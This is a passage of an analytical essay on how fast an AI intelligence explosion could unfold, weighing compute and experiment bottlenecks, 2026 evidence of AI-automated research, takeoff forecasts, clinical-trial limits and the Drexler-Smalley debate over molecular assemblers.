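Starting from today's pace also introduces an error in the other direction, because it assumes no jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can already generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 to do a day's research work. If AI had expert ability at today's running costs, that output would be equivalent to some 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands.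 A jump of that size ought to make the first doubling much shorter, unless something other than researchers is scarce.

The data behind r make this hard to judge. In the years they cover, laboratories were adding chips as fast as they were adding ideas, so some progress that the estimates credit to research may have come from the chips. That would make r too high for a period with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that laboratories make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way.

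### More researchers, same chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. If experiments are the scarce input, 20 million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists chips as a possible bottleneck three times, because a laboratory needs them to run experiments, run its AI researchers and train the next model. Many theoretical models of recursive self-improvement leave out the limit on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI thinking, not whether a shortage of experiments could stop an explosion.

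How far more thinking can make up for a lack of chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, extra thinking can raise output only up to a ceiling, which disappears if it is above 1. Suppose a laboratory relies equally on researchers and chips, and its researchers increase a hundredfold while its chips stay the same. In the standard formula, its research output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, but not quite twofold if it is 0.5. In the second case, no number of researchers could more than double the output.

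Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing is a good substitute for staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be plausible.

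Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute as an input with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, and by this measure their price rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

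Neither number can bear much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this nearly amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the pessimistic estimate depends on that number. The optimistic estimate is fragile as well. When they calculated the price of computing differently, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the wrong side of 1. (They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, which seems too kind to this one.)

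Better algorithms don't automatically relieve the shortage of compute. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the company train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Learning from small experiments would help, and researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But this changes the pessimistic model's conclusion only if the AIs keep getting better at it.

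*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that there are possible workarounds for both costly experiments and long training runs. The AI Futures Project adds that a laboratory with vast amounts of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need more thought and fewer chips. It is reasonable to expect clever researchers to adapt in these ways when a resource is scarce, but nobody has shown that the workarounds would be enough for a thousandfold gain.

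### The three months a training run takes

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, an improved AI can't do any research until it has been trained. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so in the fast scenario there may be time for only one.

Laboratories can avoid some of this wait. Fine-tuning, better tools around the model and other changes after the main training run take far less time, and Epoch AI has estimated that selected improvements of this kind each raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute would have. Forethought thinks some could go from idea to tested result in a day, but that their returns will eventually diminish and the pace will again depend on full training runs. Those runs could also get shorter. If training became ten times as efficient, a run that takes three months would reach the same ability in about nine days. But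 a laboratory that used the whole gain to train a better AI would still wait three months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such methods can reduce the wait.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is strongest for coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also asks each new model to speed up a small AI training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person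 needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

AI has also taken over more of the work besides writing code. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its models still fail at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

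Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary widely. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, but suspected that this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Based on this evidence, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that the speed-up for coding was about twofold.

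A laboratory whose staff work four times as fast does not make progress four times as fast, because it has the same chips as before. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic put the speed-up of its whole research programme at "well short of" twofold. Estimates differ on how much labour uplift would double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about fivefold would be enough if the uplift means the same people working faster, and METR guesses 3.5-fold.

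This gap matters a great deal for what happens after full automation. If progress rises as a fixed power of research labour, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress less than four times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and about twenty times as fast on Redwood's. Real laboratories may not follow a fixed power over such a range, but the comparison shows that the dispute about chips is still open inside the industry, where the data are best.

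### Choosing better experiments

If experiments are scarce, the most valuable skill is what AI researchers call research taste, which is knowing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. An AI with better taste learns more from the same chips, so it can partly escape the bottleneck that would limit 20 million mediocre researchers.

Anthropic tested one part of research judgement, choosing the next step, by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5 over the human in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview in 64%. The test is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's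 researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human did poorly.

Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a whole project, with results published in April 2026. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves on its own and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

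This is good evidence that AI can choose useful experiments towards a goal that people have set. It is weaker evidence that AI can do research with fewer chips, because the score measures how much of the gap the agents closed, not how much compute they used. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic still sees people as better at deciding which problems are worth working on. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models either, and experiments near that scale are the scarce ones in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version.

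Models do worse when there is no result to check. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, scored 60% at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing.

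### Forecasts of how long takeoff lasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around research taste. In its model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without human help until it is superintelligent. The project defines a superintelligent AI as one that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

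Whether the last stage accelerates depends on how fast the AI's taste improves compared with how fast good ideas become harder to find. The modellers estimated the first rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. In the December 2025 version, with median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the others, a growing supply of chips can still get the AI to superintelligence, but more slowly.

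Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, got a 26% chance from the model that superintelligence would arrive within a year of coding being fully automated, and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy. On this forecast, a takeoff within a year is a serious possibility but less likely than a longer one, and the fast scenario requires an even quicker takeoff.

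The mid-2026 version of the model simulates the leading AI's training run, because a software improvement has no effect until someone trains an AI with it. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the modellers also gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled sequence of steps would stretch takeoff to at least six months. But in early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste on tasks with checkable answers, which led two of the modellers to expect faster progress in research taste.

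The same update gives a simple estimate of when takeoff might begin. Kokotajlo assumes that AI now doubles coding speed, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that coding counts as fully automated at a twentyfold speed-up. Under these assumptions, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in spring 2028. His median date had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

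In other models, the change takes more years. Davidson's earlier model, published by Open Philanthropy, had a median of three years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It doesn't assume that AI ever gets superhuman taste, but in most of its simulations AI efficiency still rises at least a thousandfold by 2035, which would transform AI research over a period of years.

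### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that everyone goes as fast as is technically feasible. By late 2026, some of the people running the laboratories were saying they should go slower. In September, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up.

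Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make a company show that it monitors its automated research properly before expanding it, or limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Governments could also prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres. Competition gives each company a reason to cheat, so an agreement would need ways to check compliance. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one.

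Governments could also limit the chips available for AI development. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in mid-2026, which lets the model predict the effects of such a policy. The policy would slow the loop in either version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because AIs doing research need chips both to run on and for their experiments.

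## Whether more intelligence can replace experiments

To invent new technology, a superintelligence that comes out of the software loop would still need facts about the world that nobody has yet. An AI studying AI can run its experiments on chips, but one studying cancer has to wait for cells to grow. If an intelligent enough AI could skip most of this waiting, invention might take days, as in the 2001 story, but otherwise it could take decades.

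### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against the fast timetable in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that someone smart enough can solve problems just by thinking about them. He quoted a version of the FedEx story, then imagined that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI one day in 2045, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

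He argues that nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the answer. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argues that experiments take time. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and most experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to test the simulation against real cells, which still run at their normal speed.

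Kelly accepted that a superintelligent AI would speed up science and would ask questions no human would think of. His argument works well against a cure for ageing in a week. It doesn't support the post's opening line, which tells readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime. For that he would have needed numbers. The time a line of research takes is roughly

T = n × L

where n is the number of rounds of experiments that have to happen one after another, and L is the length of each round. If a cure for ageing needs twenty rounds of a year each, it takes twenty years, which is far too slow for the fast scenario but well within most people's lifetimes. Kelly gave no estimate of n or L.

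### Anissimov's reply

Michael Anissimov, a writer who defended the fast scenario, replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013) that people often have all the facts they need for a discovery long before they make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but for most of that time nobody built a microscope good enough to reveal cells. A superintelligence might find many such missed discoveries in the data we already have. These examples make that plausible, but they can't show how many discoveries remain or whether a cure for ageing is one of them.

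Anissimov also thought that a clever mind needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like. A few bits are enough to pick out one face from those a person remembers, whereas a biologist studying an unknown disease mechanism may not have thought of the right answer yet. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, objects to stories about superintelligences that make "impossible inferences given virtually no input data".

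Anissimov supported his case for speed with the example of the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He guessed that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, even though the laws of nature had not changed. Several of these inventions were well under way in 1939, so his estimate may be too high. Even at four times the normal pace, a century of progress would take 25 years.

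He also imagined a mind running ten million times faster than a human one, which could live through the time since the founding of Rome in about two hours. This example supports Kelly's side at least as much. A one-year clinical trial would seem to such a mind to last ten million years. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the trial, so nearly all the remaining time would be spent waiting for results.

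The more useful part of Anissimov's reply is his proposal to run experiments faster, on a smaller scale, and in parallel, and to choose them better. He agreed with Kelly that physical tests would still be needed to check models.

### Fewer rounds, and shorter ones

Choosing experiments better reduces the number needed. Anissimov suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. This is possible in some cases. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals has some effect, and the chemicals can be mixed without interfering with one another. A researcher can test a mixture of 500, keep whichever half contains the active one, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

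Running experiments in parallel saves even more time. Anissimov described a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The system could test the whole list in one round.

| Method | Experiments | Rounds | Time if each round takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemical at a time | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 19 years |
| Halving the list each time | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks |
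| All at once | 1,000 | 1 | 1 week |

In this example, a laboratory with enough robots does better than even the best possible choice of experiments, without needing special intelligence. Both methods still need at least one round of experiments. Parallel testing also stops helping when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. For example, a chemical that works in a dish must then be tested in an animal, and the results may lead researchers to change the chemical.

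Simulation can make L much shorter if someone knows the rules and has the computing power to apply them. Engineers already calculate whether a bridge will stand instead of building several to find out. Anissimov expected much the same for biology. When he wrote, large computers could simulate a few hundred atoms for a few microseconds, and he thought a superintelligence would simulate far bigger systems and extract rules of thumb from them. AI's success at predicting protein shapes partly supports this, though that AI learned from decades of laboratory measurements. Nobody has measurements of that quality for most of what happens in a human body over several years, and a simulation can't predict a side effect whose cause is missing from its equations.

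Another way to shorten L is to study animals with shorter lives. A roundworm lives for two or three weeks, so a laboratory can follow about twenty successive lifetimes in a year. A mouse lives for two or three years. However, results in animals may not carry over to people. Biologists have known since 1993 that changing a single gene can double a roundworm's lifespan, but they still have no treatment with a comparable effect in humans.

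At some point, then, researchers have to try the treatment on people. How long the trial must run depends a great deal on what they want to know. Roughly 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, and a one-year trial would be enough to detect a treatment that halved that rate. With 1,000 people on the treatment and 1,000 on a placebo, about 25 would die in the first group and 50 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This would be an extraordinary result, because death rates double about every eight years of age, so the treated 80-year-olds would be dying at the rate of people in their early seventies.

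No trial could quickly show that a treatment lets people live to 150. Even if a 75-year-old took it today, nobody would know for 75 years whether it had worked. More money, more patients or a faster computer would not shorten the wait. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI may help double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but he notes that people might not yet know it had done so.

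Researchers can look for an early sign instead. Some use "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as proteins in the blood. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI, announced that its drug rentosertib had reversed patients' biological age according to six such clocks. If clocks like these reliably predicted how long people will live, researchers could test treatments for ageing in months. But a drug might change the proteins a clock measures without affecting lifespan, so researchers have to check the clocks' predictions by following treated people for long enough to see when they die.

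### Marginal returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives Amodei's own estimate of how fast biology could progress. He rejects both the idea that AI will transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence will add very little. Economists call the extra output from adding one more worker the marginal return to labour, and Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Smarter scientists may add little to a laboratory with too few experiments, just as more pilots add nothing to an air force with too few planes.

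He lists several things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and people react at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few collider results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead. Laws and social customs restrict what anyone may do, and an AI with good values would respect them. Nothing can break the laws of physics. Many of these limits loosen with time. An AI that lacks data this year might design an instrument that supplies it in three years.

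Amodei estimates that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, counted from when "powerful AI" first exists. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct laboratories remotely, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He describes his essay as informed guesses about what happens if everything goes right.

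Amodei thinks that biology gains about one major new tool or technique a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. So Amodei thinks that a much larger number of better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

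Amodei's tenfold estimate is weakest in its treatment of the work biologists do besides making major discoveries. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half keeps its present pace, total progress is only about 5.5 times as fast. Amodei gets to ten by assuming that the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries. His evidence about CRISPR also relies on hindsight. Knowing in 2024 which of the many odd facts from the 1980s was worth pursuing makes it easy to overlook the experiments an AI would have run on the others, and their number is much harder to estimate.

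Amodei says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both mean going at least a hundred times as fast, but the one-year scenario leaves less time for experiments, which have to be repeated a certain number of times, with a minimum length for each repetition. With enough laboratories, AIs could pursue thousands of projects at once and finish an enormous number of them in year six, but they would finish none in week six. In terms of the formula, parallel work multiplies the output at the end of T but doesn't shorten T, and the fast scenario needs a short T.

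Amodei expects clinical trials to fit within this schedule because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. When a treatment works very well, they can tell sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. If each drug takes about a year and a field needs a few tries, the process takes a few years. This schedule depends on AI finding treatments with large effects, which is plausible for some diseases and unknown for most.

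Amodei's estimate also gives little weight to powerful AI building even more powerful AI. He writes in a footnote that this will probably happen but will matter less than one might imagine, because other things will limit progress by then. Those limits might not hold if superintelligence arrives within months of powerful AI. It might design far better instruments, or robots to run them, and laboratories would then expand much faster than Amodei assumes. That would allow far more experiments, and miniature experiments could also be quicker. It would help less with a trial that has to observe people for a year.

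By 2026 Amodei had changed his estimate of when powerful AI could arrive, but he had not argued for a different speed of progress afterward. The 2024 essay says that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) uses the same definition and says that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. It also says that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help, a kind of improvement that the footnote in the 2024 essay played down.

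### A century in a decade

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes a common scale for forecasts of how fast physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics will advance once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. The scale counts how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, they will make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect these fields to keep making close to one year of progress per calendar year.

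Amodei's figure for biology is about ten. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches ten or more for technology as a whole by a different argument, based on how quickly the total amount of thinking that goes into research is growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AIs of that ability could grow 25-fold a year. This hardly affects the total while AI does little research, but once AI does as much as all human researchers together, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

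Forethought estimates that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or a little less than one doubling a year. This estimate accounts for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. In Forethought's conservative case, the largest training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback loop and other trends slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years.

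That leaves a very large margin, but the calculation so far assumes that research needs only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, Forethought raises the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times smaller than the increase in its conservative case. (The text once gives the low end as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match its table.) Forethought concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

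The conclusion depends heavily on the allowance for experiments, which Forethought chose rather than derived. Forethought assumes that AI can always make up for scarce laboratories by doing about ten times as much thinking. If thinking can't replace experiments so easily, the margin disappears. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the earlier example of researchers and chips, extra thinking could at most double what the existing laboratories produce. Even with ten million times as much thinking, getting 600 times the effective effort would require about 300 times as much laboratory capacity. Nobody has measured this elasticity for science as a whole.

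Forethought gives several reasons to expect more substitution than this. With so much labour available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. AIs could also reanalyse existing data and run simulations. Companies would have a strong reason to build more laboratories, first with people doing the manual work under AI direction and later with robots. These are good arguments against a low limit on substitution, although the last one makes the speed of science depend on how quickly laboratories can be built.

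Forethought also points out that the slowest field doesn't set the pace of overall progress. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, there could be a century's worth of development if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough. That is true of progress averaged across fields, but an average that can rise without any progress in medicine is a poor guide to how much most people would gain. Someone with Alzheimer's disease gets little from 300 years of progress in mathematics unless some of it leads to a treatment, and Forethought names drug development as a field that would speed up less.

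### A proof in a day and a drug in years

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how much fields already differ in their dependence on experiments. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that people had worked on since 1991. The proof also settles two other famous conjectures in every dimension. It took about a day to confirm the proof by putting it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI published the original and Lean versions on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Mathematicians don't have to wait for an experiment, because a proof contains everything needed to check it.

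A drug molecule contains no such evidence that it works. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final trial before a company asks for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AI found the protein to target and the molecule that blocks it, and the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

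Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that the company's record for developing a drug candidate from scratch is 9 to 18 months. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The Phase III trial is quite traditional. 320 patients take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors know which.

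The trial lasts a year because its main measure, according to Respiratory Therapy, is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. An earlier trial with 71 patients found signs of a benefit after only 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. But if the gap between drug and placebo grows steadily, it is less than a quarter as large after 12 weeks as after 52, so a 12-week trial would need about 19 times as many patients to detect it equally clearly, or some 6,000 instead of 320. Recruiting that many would be very difficult for a rare disease, though not impossible with unlimited money. The shorter trial still wouldn't show whether the benefit lasts or what the drug does to people in later months.

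Only part of the remaining wait is fixed. Each patient has to take the drug for a year if the trial is to measure a year's decline, but the other two or three years go on finding patients, analysing results and getting approval, which more staff, more hospitals or different rules could shorten. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped the intermediate Phase 2b trial in China and went straight to Phase 3. This removed one delay, but it means a bigger and more expensive trial starts with less evidence behind it.

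A simple calculation shows why faster invention alone helps so little. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI does everything else instantly, the drug still takes six years:

speed-up = 10 / 6 ≈ 1.7

Even if extra intelligence eliminated the four years not spent on trials, the programme would be less than twice as fast. If drugs are typical of biology, Amodei's estimate requires the whole programme to be ten times as fast, so the trials would have to take no more than one year in total. That is why so much of his case depends on treatments that work well enough to need only short trials.

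AI could still produce many more drugs without making any single one arrive sooner. More than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail, according to *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点* (2026), the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie's report on a pharmaceutical forum. If AI chose candidates well enough for half to succeed, the same number of trials would yield at least five times as many new medicines. There is little evidence yet on whether AI can choose that well. *AI Meets IPF*, which reports an earlier trial by the researchers behind rentosertib, states that no drug from AI-powered discovery had successfully passed through clinical testing at the time of publication.

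Several experts at the forum warned that AI was increasing the number of candidate molecules faster than laboratories and clinics could test them. Scientists in other fields report a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

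A backlog can grow even while testing speeds up. A laboratory that tests twice as many ideas but thinks of three times as many will have more results and a longer list of ideas to test. The answers are also scientists' own impressions of AI as an assistant, and most of these scientists still work in laboratories where people do the experiments. If AI came to run the laboratories too, the backlog might shrink, depending on how quickly anyone could build the equipment.

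## Whether molecular machines could be built in days and copy themselves

Waiting for new equipment would matter much less if a machine could make almost any product, including copies of itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such a machine in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and called it an assembler. The fastest scenarios depend on it. In the story of May 2001, a superintelligence builds one within days by designing proteins and ordering them by mail.

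### Why an assembler has to copy itself

Drexler defines an assembler as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react when they collide in the right way. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tool, press it against a chosen spot until a bond formed, and pull away, leaving some atoms behind. It would build an object by repeating this process, which chemists call mechanosynthesis, at one spot after another.

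Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposes more than a million operations per second for each device, according to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). If a single assembler placed a million atoms a second, it would take 1.6 billion years to place the roughly 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. But if the assembler itself consisted of a billion atoms, it could build a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the two could build two more in the next 17 minutes. After 46 doublings, or about 13 hours, there would be more than a gram of assemblers.

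Molecular assemblers could make things quickly only if they were tiny, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley said in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. A coffee cup holds billions of assemblers if each fits into a cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide. If each takes up a cubic centimetre, the cup holds too few, and making anything takes years.

Copying also turns grams into tonnes. If one gram of machines doubled every day for 40 days, the result would be:

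1 gram × 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² grams ≈ 1.1 million tonnes

The machines would need energy to copy themselves. Bacteria use about 10,000 joules for each gram of growth, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025). At that rate, the 550,000 tonnes added on day 40 would need an average of 64 gigawatts, the output of about 64 large power stations. Solar panels producing that much power would cover about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greater London. On day 48 the machines would need nearly as much power as humanity uses now, and on day 62 more than the Earth receives from the Sun.

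Feedstock and waste heat set limits too. If the machines were made of carbon taken from the air, on day 40 they would use up all the carbon dioxide in the lowest 1.6 kilometres of air above those panels. Oil would be an easier source, since half a million tonnes is a few percent of what the world pumps in a day. The machines would also have to spread out to shed heat. If they were packed into a solid cube about 100 metres wide, its surface would have to reach about 1,800 °C, hot enough to melt steel, to radiate 64 gigawatts.

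Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that some machines would also wear out or switch to making other products. If the population therefore grew by 80% a day instead of doubling, a gram would become a million tonnes in 47 days rather than 40. Forty days is still physically conceivable for machines that are spread thinly and well supplied, if someone can build the first gram.

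### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley thought nobody would ever build a molecular assembler. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley (2001) argued that a chemical bond depends on the exact position of every atom nearby, so an assembler would have to control all of them and not just the one it was adding. In the 1997 interview he had put the number at 10 to 20 atoms, each able to move in three directions. He said an arm for each atom would not fit into a space a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide, which he called the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it, so that the arm could not let go.

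Drexler replied in an open letter, which opens the exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. His devices would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they stick to their neighbours. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, put molecules together in the right order without such fingers.

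Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing made in water can include steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes and no roaming robots. He now described a nanofactory, a desktop machine in which conveyors carry molecules to fixed devices that press them together in a dry environment. Smalley doubted that pressing would be enough. He wrote that a robot arm would get a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want", and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

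Drexler had the better argument about fingers, since his proposal didn't need them. Only experiments could show how long Smalley's list was, and in 2003 there were hardly any. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gave the lack of experiments as the reason it could not judge the proposal. It identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would reach. A Royal Society report was more dismissive, and Open Philanthropy still found no scientific consensus in 2015.

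### What chemists could build atom by atom in 2026

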